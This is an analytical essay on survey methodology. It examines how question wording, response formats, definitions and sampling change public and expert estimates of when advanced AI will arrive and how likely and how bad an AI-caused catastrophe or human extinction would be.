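Numerical answers are easier to check, as long as the survey reports medians. The formula keeps respondents in the same order, so the person in the middle for ten years is also in the middle for fifty. Applying the formula to a mean doesn't work. If one person says 0% for ten years and another says 10%, their mean is 5%, which the formula converts to 23% for fifty years, but converting each answer separately gives a mean of 20.5%.

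### When the public expects very capable AI

Surveys have found both very early and rather late public expectations for the arrival of advanced AI. In an early example from 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The results appear in *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

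The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. For 2028, a quarter of respondents said 30% or less and another quarter said 70% or more. Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2026. The same method gave a 50% chance by 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016, but their survey used a stricter definition.

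Because these are medians of percentages, we can compare them with a constant yearly chance. A constant chance that gives 54% in ten years would give 79% in twenty and 98% in fifty, both higher than people's answers. The lower answers could be sensible, since a machine that hasn't arrived by 2038 may be harder to build than anyone thought. People may also avoid the top of the scale.

Respondents to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey expected even earlier dates. According to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median US adult expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

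By contrast, the public gave a later date than experts did in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. In the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median year as 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

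| Survey | What people dated | Median answer from the US public |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 (GovAI) | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| AIMS (Sentience Institute) | AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, none of them defined | 2, 5 and 5 years away |
| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2037 |

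The same LEAP round shows that people can agree about the near future and still disagree about the next decade. Participants forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. AI's limit was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, before it closed, a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already passing the public's forecast for December.

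The public's two medians imply a sharp slowdown in AI progress. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December is one doubling in about eight months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median answer was 2037. Experts also expected progress to slow, but by much less. The public's answers suggest that many people looking far ahead add a little to today's level instead of imagining repeated doublings. They don't prove that individuals were inconsistent, because the two medians may come from different people.

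YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked 1,099 US adult citizens how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare "a decade from now". For creating software, 34% said AI was already better than people and 37% said it would be in ten years. For driving, the share rose from 14% to 22%, and for diagnosing medical conditions from 22% to 31%. For translation it fell from 47% to 45%, a difference well within the margin of error. Perhaps people expect AI progress to stall, but many may have given their general opinion of AI twice.

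Other polls from 2026 tend to ask about speed instead of dates. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that a slight majority of US adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone who gave that answer could have moved their forecast for AGI from 2100 to 2070, or from 2035 to 2028.

### Why the public looks early in some surveys and late in others

The difference may come from how the surveys defined their terms. AIMS gave no definitions, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "artificial general intelligence" meant. Their median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for human-level AI, which suggests that many took AGI to mean something less than human-level, perhaps a chatbot that can discuss any subject. LEAP described a precise test on which AI had a known score. A person could therefore believe both that "general" AI is almost here and that AI is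 a decade away from reliably completing eight-hour software tasks.

Even experts' dates move by decades when the definition changes. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but they didn't give the full automation of all occupations a 50% chance until 2116, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent. The public's answers from 2018 also look less naive beside the 2047 date than they did beside the earlier expert estimate of 2061.

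Zhang and Dafoe doubted that differing definitions explained why their respondents expected machine intelligence so much earlier than experts. They cited a 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk with different wording, which found median probabilities of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. But the pilot asked about AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", while the experts had predicted when machines would be better than all humans. The public therefore gave early dates under two fairly modest definitions, but neither survey shows what dates they would have given under the experts' definition.

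Answers also depend on who is sampled. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared responses to the 2024 AIMS survey from 1,099 people recruited to be nationally representative and 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in research. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific sample was more familiar with AI, with 64% reporting that they had talked to an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But fewer of them thought sentient AI already existed (11%, compared with 17% of the representative sample).

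If people with less experience of AI are more likely to think that advanced AI is already here, a representative sample will tend to give earlier dates. LEAP's public participants are largely people who were especially engaged in earlier research, and weighting their answers to match the population may not make those answers representative. Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably account for the gap between their samples. They also found that Prolific users saw less risk from AI, and Rethink Priorities recruited on Prolific too, so its figures of 9% and 22% may be somewhat low.

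The question's format may have pushed Zhang and Dafoe's respondents towards early dates. If people who had no idea said "fifty-fifty" for ten years, their answers for twenty and fifty years had to be at least as high, and an analyst would read the three numbers as a confident forecast of rapid progress. The median of 54% for ten years fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief in rapid progress. Asking a random half of the sample about ten years first, and the other half about fifty years first, would show how much the order matters.

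These explanations are compatible, and the surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much each contributes. The surveys were also conducted years apart. Hardly anyone in 2018 had used a chatbot that could write an essay, and by 2026 many people had seen one make mistakes.

### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Fixed-year questions ask how likely an event is by a given year, while fixed-probability questions ask by what year the event reaches a given probability. A consistent person's answers to both would fall on the same curve of probability over time.

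*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used both formats in May 2024, and each respondent answered in only one. The event was the arrival of AI that can perceive and feel, which is neither AGI nor a catastrophe, but the two formats could cause the same trouble for either of those. The median answers from the public sample of 825 US adults were:

| Fixed year | Median chance | Fixed probability | Median year |
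|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 10% | 2030 |
| 2034 | 30% | 50% | 2050 |
| 2100 | 60% | 90% | 2075 |

Taken literally, people who named years were 90% sure that AI would have subjective experience by 2075, while people who named percentages were only 60% sure that it would by 2100. The fixed-probability format, which asked for years, did not allow the answer "never", and this probably explains much of the difference. In a separate question, the public's median chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%. Someone who believes that can be at most 75% sure that AI will ever have it, but the format still required a year by which they would be 90% sure.

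Some people may have typed a very distant year instead. The mean year for a 90% chance was 2282, two centuries later than the median. According to the paper, the missing option may have led to earlier and less reliable forecasts.

The two formats gave more similar results near the middle of the curve. When the researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats in people's median dates, although a straight line between the fixed-year medians for 2034 and 2100 crosses 50% at about 2078, much later than 2050. A survey that needs only a rough central date could probably use either format. The fixed-year format is safer for estimating the chance that something happens this century, because respondents who doubt it will ever happen can give a low number for 2100.

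AIMS used another format for sentient AI, asking people to guess how many years away it was without mentioning probability. An answer of "five years" could then mean the most likely date, the earliest plausible one, or the date by which the person would be fairly sure it would exist. People also like round numbers, so "five years" may be no more precise than "soon".

Pollsters can avoid some of these problems by offering ranges of years. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, offered options from "already exists" to "more than 20 years", as well as "never" and "not sure". It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, and very few chose "never" for either. Yet on another question, 15% thought expert-level AI would be prevented,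 and 23% thought superhuman AI would be. Some of them may have meant that governments or technical obstacles would delay it, so "never" needs a follow-up question too.

Respondents also read, in the survey's description of superhuman AI, that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Telling people this before asking them for dates was a poor choice, because it could sway their answers. It doesn't seem to have persuaded many, since few respondents thought superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI.

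### Predicting the panel instead of the world

LEAP's first round, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel's own members would choose each scenario in 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) shows that the question didn't ask how likely each scenario was.

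The expected share of votes can be very different from the chance of the event. Let p be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would vote "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share who would vote "rapid" if it weren't. The expected share is

s = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose p is 10%, a is 80% and b is 15%. Then s is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 21.5%, more than twice the forecaster's actual probability. A forecaster who reported the single most likely result instead of the average would say about 15%, because progress probably won't be rapid.

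Working back from the experts' answers to their probability of rapid progress requires guessing their values for a and b. With the same a and b, an answer of 23% implies a 12% chance of rapid progress. If a is 90% and b is 5%, it implies 21%. The survey didn't collect a or b, so the experts' probability can't be recovered from their answers.

The institute asked in this way because the panel's votes in 2030 will give a definite result against which to score the forecasts, even if people still argue about whether progress was rapid. After the criticism, it corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not fix the data, because some people had probably answered the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress, and at least one panelist later said so. Members of the public answered the same question and were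 presumably no better at spotting the difference.

Even when everyone understands the question, asking people to guess others' opinions measures something different from asking for their own. Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, but only 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's.

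LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is better because participants gave a probability, but it still relies on the panel's judgement. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet that standard for a while before most panelists agreed that it had.

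The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would ever be recognised and, if it was, a median year of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. Experts' conditional estimates were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is about seven years too early.

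### Asking for both dates

A survey can connect the arrival of AGI to catastrophe by asking how likely AGI is by each of several dates, and then how likely it is to cause a global catastrophe within ten years of its arrival. A respondent might give a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in the decade after it arrives, whenever that is.

This respondent's answers imply a 2% to 5% chance of a catastrophe from AGI by 2050. The upper limit is 0.50 × 0.10, because the AGI has to exist first. The lower limit is 0.20 × 0.10, because any AGI that arrives by 2035 will have had its full ten years by 2045. If the respondent separately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 15%, they may be worried about AI that falls short of AGI, such as a system that helps terrorists make a pathogen. Otherwise their answers are inconsistent. An interviewer could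 ask a follow-up question to find out which is the case.

The same numbers can be used to work out how news about when AGI will arrive should change a respondent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the respondent came to believe that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and kept their other answers the same, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AGI by 2050 should be at least 5%. Researchers have tested this kind of link by telling randomly assigned groups different arrival dates. In an ordinary poll, half the sample should estimate the chance of catastrophe before answering any questions about AGI, since thinking about when it might arrive could change the estimate.

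## Asking how bad it would be

Pollsters rarely ask people how bad an AI catastrophe would be. They usually write the severity into the question by asking about "harm", "destruction" or "extinction", and respondents have to imagine the details.

### What the outcome phrases leave open

Polls use a range of phrases for the outcome, and these differ in how much harm they require.

| Phrase | Who has to die? | Could humanity recover? |
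|---|---|---|
| "Harm humanity" | Nobody. Mass unemployment would count | Probably |
| "Threaten human survival" | Nobody, if people overcome the threat | Yes, if people overcome the threat |
| "Destroy humanity" | Perhaps everyone, but a collapse of civilisation with survivors might count | Unclear |
| "Cause human extinction" | Everyone, though perhaps over generations | No |

None of these phrases specifies who is responsible. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, some respondents would say AI caused the extinction and others would say the terrorist did. Someone who counts only machines acting on their own will give a lower estimate than someone who counts every disaster in which AI played a part, even if the two agree about what will happen.

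"Extinction" is the clearest of the four, but it leaves open how people die. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports the five studies in the US and China described earlier. Participants split about evenly between imagining a sudden extinction and a gradual one. Most assumed a catastrophe that involved a great deal of suffering and killed everyone alive. Participants also thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, so how a respondent pictures extinction affects how bad it seems.

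Specialists' public warnings vary in the same way. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10%. His warning specifies both the severity and a numerical probability. By contrast, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported this under a headline about extinction, but people could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying.

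Even the technical term "existential catastrophe" has no agreed meaning. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several definitions, including ones based on the loss of humanity's potential and on the loss of expected value. Survey writers who use the idea have to choose which outcomes to include. Kestin and Soares combined extinction with permanent disempowerment in one question, so their results can't show whether a respondent expects AI to kill everyone or to take over and keep people alive.

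### How fast estimates fall as the disaster grows

A good way to test whether people adjust likelihood to severity is to ask the same group about a small disaster and a huge one, both defined in numbers. LEAP did this in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put its chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, but the public's estimate was 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Members of the public may not have thought of these, particularly if "AI disaster" made them think of robots.

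The word "or" makes the question hard to interpret because it treats 50 deaths and $100 billion in losses as equivalent. A cyberattack that cost banks $100 billion and hurt nobody would count, but an accident that killed 49 people would not. Some of the gap between the groups may come from different views of how likely a purely financial disaster is.

The larger disaster was a global catastrophe related to AI, which today would mean more than 820 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates of its probability as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The larger disaster was 31 times less likely than the smaller one by 2050, according to the experts' estimates.

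Even so, the larger disaster accounts for nearly all the expected deaths in their forecasts. Using the minimum death toll for each, the smaller disaster has 0.62 × 50, or 31, expected deaths, and the larger has 0.02 × 820 million, or about 16 million.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the public's estimate only for the smaller disaster. If the public's estimates fell as steeply as the experts', its figure for the larger one would be about 1.1%. Earlier surveys provide a rough check, but they asked about extinction by 2100, so the comparison needs a measure of steepness that allows for different death tolls. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of the smaller and larger disasters, and D₁ and D₂ the minimum numbers of deaths. The average cut in probability for each tenfold rise in deaths is then

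1 − (p₂ / p₁)^(1/k), where k = log₁₀(D₂ / D₁)

For the experts, k is about 7.2, because going from 50 to 820 million takes a little over seven tenfold increases. Their estimates fell by 38% on average with each tenfold rise in deaths.

If we assume a constant yearly risk, the public's 35% by 2050 becomes about 73% by 2100. The table compares this with three earlier medians for extinction from AI, one from Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey and two from the college graduates who answered in both formats.

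| Group | Smaller disaster | Larger disaster | Cut per tenfold rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by 2050 | 62% | 2% (a tenth of humanity dies) | 38% |
| Public, by 2100, with Rethink Priorities' median | 73% | 15% (extinction) | 18% |
| Public, by 2100, with graduates' percentage answer | 73% | 2% (extinction) | 35% |
| Public, by 2100, with graduates' "1 in X" answer | 73% | 1 in 30 million (extinction) | 87% |

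As the disaster gets worse, the public's estimates fall half as steeply as the experts', about as steeply, or much more steeply, depending on which survey supplies the second figure. The Rethink Priorities comparison is probably the fairest, since that survey and LEAP both aimed to represent US adults and both asked for ordinary probabilities. It suggests the public sees small AI disasters as less likely than experts do, but doesn't lower its estimates as much for worse ones. However, the surveys were three years apart and used different samples, so this conclusion is tentative.

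Someone whose probability estimates fall only slightly as severity rises isn't necessarily making a mistake. They might think that any AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity could kill everyone, in which case the two outcomes should have similar probabilities. Some LEAP forecasters instead argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before anything killed 10% of the population. Both views are reasonable, and a survey could ask respondents which they hold.

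Estimates for the larger disaster also depend on what kind of AI people have in mind. LEAP asked for forecasts under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. A poll that doesn't describe the AI will combine answers from people picturing a better chatbot and people picturing something much more powerful.

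### From most people dying to everyone dying

Many specialists in existential risk think extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people, because survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this by comparing peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but thought the difference between the last two was greater.

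How bad a catastrophe would be depends on whether future generations count. If a catastrophe kills 80% of today's 8.2 billion people, about 6.6 billion die. Killing the remaining 20% adds 1.6 billion deaths, so by deaths alone the first loss is four times as bad as the second. But extinction also prevents everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative estimate, and if each of those counts as much as a life today, the second loss is more than a million times as bad as the first.

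Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

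The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third kept the human deaths, but the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe. In the last version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

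| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human deaths, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

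Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the immediate victims and neglected the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the conclusion about immediate victims, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe did less immediate harm to humans. The sterility result in the US sample, however, fell just short of statistical significance.

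The reminder is weaker evidence of neglect. Participants read a request to "please remember to consider" the long term, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the researchers wanted. About half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after reading it. Some of them may care more about people who are alive than about people who might exist later, a moral view that many philosophers share.

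A second problem is that only people who gave the expected ranking answered the main question, and the version they read may have affected whether they gave it. In Britain, 83% of people given no further information gave that ranking, compared with 78% of those who read the reminder. But these exclusions can't explain the main result. Even if we count everyone excluded as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who did find it uniquely bad is still 19% without further information, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

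Replacing "kills most people" with "causes extinction" in a poll question may therefore hardly change how bad the outcome seems to the public, even though it makes the outcome seem much worse to specialists. A rating scale could easily hide this difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, both groups might give extinction a 7, but a specialist might consider it a million times worse than the 80% catastrophe and a member of the public only slightly worse.

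Pollsters also can't assume that everyone thinks extinction would be bad. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans to choose between "bad" and "not bad", 78% said bad. When Coleman and colleagues added the option "neither good nor bad", 66% to 70% said bad in three samples, and 7% to 9% said good. A respondent who isn't worried about extinction from AI may therefore think it likely but not especially terrible.

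### Ranking extinction against other problems

People can call extinction terrible and still give other problems a higher priority. In one study by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another group of 251 Americans ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average.

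| Goal | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 2.73 for extinction and no more than 2.2 for any other goal. If every rank had been equally common, it would have been about 2.3. The higher figure means that many people must have ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. Few may have seen it as the middling problem that "sixth out of eight" suggests.

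The question format probably explains much of the difference between the 63% and the sixth place. People can agree with a statement without weighing it against other concerns, but ranking extinction first means putting healthcare and poverty below it. Different people also answered the two questions, in 2022 and 2024, though opinion seems unlikely to have changed so much in between.

Coleman and colleagues then tested whether people would give extinction a higher priority if they thought harder about how severe it is. All 1,000 participants said how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk of everyone dying in a city of one million. The city question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it reminded people how much larger the world is.

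The lower threshold was still very high in terms of expected deaths. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as the city. If someone judged by expected deaths alone and would make the city's risk the top priority only if the disaster were certain, they should give the same priority to a 1 in 8,200 chance of extinction, or about 0.012%. People don't have to judge this way, since top priority may also depend on whether anything can reduce the risk, but the comparison shows how little the thresholds fell relative to the increase in deaths.

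Lowering the threshold didn't change people's priorities either. Participants rated whether they favoured reducing extinction risk or spending on five current problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

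Another experiment gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method of multiplying the chance of an event by its impact. The training didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but it cut their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. It included the example of a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for. This may have made participants think of disasters as unlikely, or the training may have made them more careful with probabilities in general.

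The untrained group in this experiment scored −0.68 on the priority scale, so it favoured current problems. The comparable group in the city experiment, two months earlier, had favoured preventing extinction. The gap between these two groups is about twelve times as large as the difference the city question produced. The surveys asked their questions in a different order, which may have affected the answers more than any of the teaching did.

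Someone who ranks extinction last may think it unlikely, care mainly about people who are suffering now, or doubt that governments know how to prevent it. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the last two possibilities in detail.

### How severity changes the meaning of "unlikely"

People tend to read a word such as "unlikely" as meaning a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. Adam Harris and Adam Corner demonstrated this "severity effect" in 2011.

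*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment about a rise in sea level that was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People gave this phrase a higher number when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island, even though the rise was the same.

An older study seemed to show the opposite. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people read the same phrase as a lower chance when it described a hurricane than when it described snow flurries. Harris and Corner attributed this result to hurricanes being much rarer than snow flurries. Readers seem to combine the phrase with what they already know about how often such things happen. The island experiment avoids this problem by keeping the event the same.

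Human extinction would be very severe, which could raise the probability people attach to the word "unlikely", but it has never happened, which could lower that probability.

One explanation for the severity effect is that people want to avoid the worse mistake. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is somewhere between 0% and 20%, with every value equally plausible, and that the harm from a wrong guess grows in proportion to the error. If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, the best answer is the midpoint, 10%. If guessing too low is c times as bad, the best answer is the point with a fraction c/(c + 1) of the plausible values below it. With c = 9, that fraction is 90% and the best answer is 18%. The same information therefore leads to an estimate nearly twice as high when the disaster is severe.

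People who issue warnings may exaggerate for the same reason. Liefgreen and colleagues gave weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical chance of various impacts, such as flood damage, and asked them to choose a warning from a grid with one axis for likelihood and another for severity. Overall, forecasters chose a higher likelihood category for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance, even though they could express severity separately.

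In the main study, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, whereas a pilot study had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. When the researchers instead looked at how severe each forecaster considered the impact, they found the effect in every country. That result is more consistent but weaker evidence, because a forecaster who felt alarmed might have raised both ratings.

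The two findings suggest opposite effects in polls on extinction. Suppose a respondent gives mass unemployment and extinction a 30% chance each. If "unlikely" covers higher chances when the outcome is worse, the respondent might call extinction "unlikely" and mass unemployment "somewhat likely". If the respondent behaves like the forecasters and wants to sound a warning, they might do the reverse. It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger, because a poll respondent is neither interpreting someone else's forecast nor issuing an official one.

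A poll that offers only verbal answers therefore can't show that people think extinction is less probable than a milder outcome. Even if fewer of them call extinction "likely", part of the gap could come from the word meaning something different for each outcome. Readers of the results may also take "27% say extinction is likely" to imply a higher probability than they would if the headline were about job losses.

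Verbal answers vary a good deal even without this effect. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on probability phrases. On average, "rare" meant 10% and "very likely" meant 84%, but people disagreed widely about both.

Printing numbers beside the phrases can reduce the confusion. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 people, using formats such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". A poll should use the same ranges for every outcome it asks about. Numbers don't remove the problem entirely. Liefgreen and colleagues cite evidence that severity also affects how people interpret percentages and ratios.

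## Why polls on AI and extinction report such different totals

Between October 2025 and September 2026, several US polls asked people whether AI might destroy, endanger or harm humanity. Their headline totals included 53% in October, 27% in early June, and 63% and 73% in September. These totals differ partly because the polls asked different questions and counted different answers. Some of the September rise may be real, but changes in opinion could explain all the differences only if public fear had halved in about seven months and then more than doubled in under four.

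### What the polls asked

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and The Argument measured likelihood. The news outlet Politico asked how large the risk was, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that poll's main results. The Quinnipiac University Poll and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) measured worry.

| Poll | Date and sample | Outcome | Answers in the total | Total |
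|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 US adults | AI destroys humanity | Likely | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Advanced AI destroys humanity | Risk is "almost certain", "significant" or moderate | 63% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026, US public | AI models act on their own to harm people | Worried | More than half |
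| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The polls also differ in how much they leave to the respondent.

| Poll | Likelihood | Time horizon | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | Fixed in words | Open | Partly open, since some people might survive |
| The Argument | Fixed in words | Open | Fixed at extinction |
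| Politico | Fixed loosely, as a size of risk | Open | Partly open |
| CBS News | Open | Open | Open, since any harm to people counts |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Open | Open | Open, since people might overcome the threat |

None of the five published results has a time horizon, so timing probably explains little of the difference between them. Asking about a near date would presumably have lowered all five, as it did in the 2023 polls that asked about several periods.

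Severity and likelihood probably explain much more of the difference. The lowest total comes from the only poll that both clearly asks about extinction and counts just those who call it likely. The highest comes from a poll that counts people even if they think the chance is tiny or that humanity will survive.

A YouGov poll from about the same time as Quinnipiac's gives a rough idea of how much this matters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Unless moderates were more worried than liberals, the national total must have been below 61%, at least 12 points lower than Quinnipiac's. Both polls measured concern, so the response format can't explain much of that gap. The wording may explain some of it, because the "end of humanity" is a more extreme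 outcome than a potential threat to survival. The survey method may also contribute, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone and YouGov uses an online panel.

The 26-point gap between Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument is harder to explain, because both counted people who said "likely". Some respondents may expect AI to destroy civilisation without killing everyone, and they might count in the first poll but not the second. It seems doubtful that a quarter of the country holds that view. The answer options may also have differed. If one poll offered "somewhat likely" and the other only "likely" and "unlikely", the first would include more people who think the chance is, say, 30%. The Argument's article doesn't quote the question, so its readers can't check the answer options.

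### How one poll can produce four totals

Politico's poll shows how much a total depends on which answers the pollster or journalist adds together. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the shares of respondents at the lower end of the scale.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Share | This answer or a higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
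| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | |
| No answer | 15% | |

A journalist could truthfully report 17%, 37%, 63% or 78%. Sputnik led with the claim that most Americans think the risk is real, and cited the 78%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the 63% and presented a judgement about risk as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, although a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* similarly changed Yahoo/YouGov's result by reporting that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day". Someone who calls an event likely may still think there is a 40% chance that it won't happen.

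The other polls' totals all fit on Politico's scale. The Argument's 27% falls between the shares who called the risk almost certain and at least significant. Quinnipiac's 73% falls between the shares who called it at least moderate and at least small. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned are close to the 37% who told Politico the risk was at least significant. A single public could therefore have produced all four figures without anyone changing their mind, though this doesn't prove that the polls found the same opinions.

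People who didn't answer could account for the gap between Politico's total of 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%. About 15% gave Politico no answer, compared with 2% for Quinnipiac's question about survival. If the people who didn't answer had split the same way as everyone else, both totals would have been about 74% (63/85 for Politico and 73/98 for Quinnipiac). People with no opinion may lean differently from people with one, so the match could be a coincidence.

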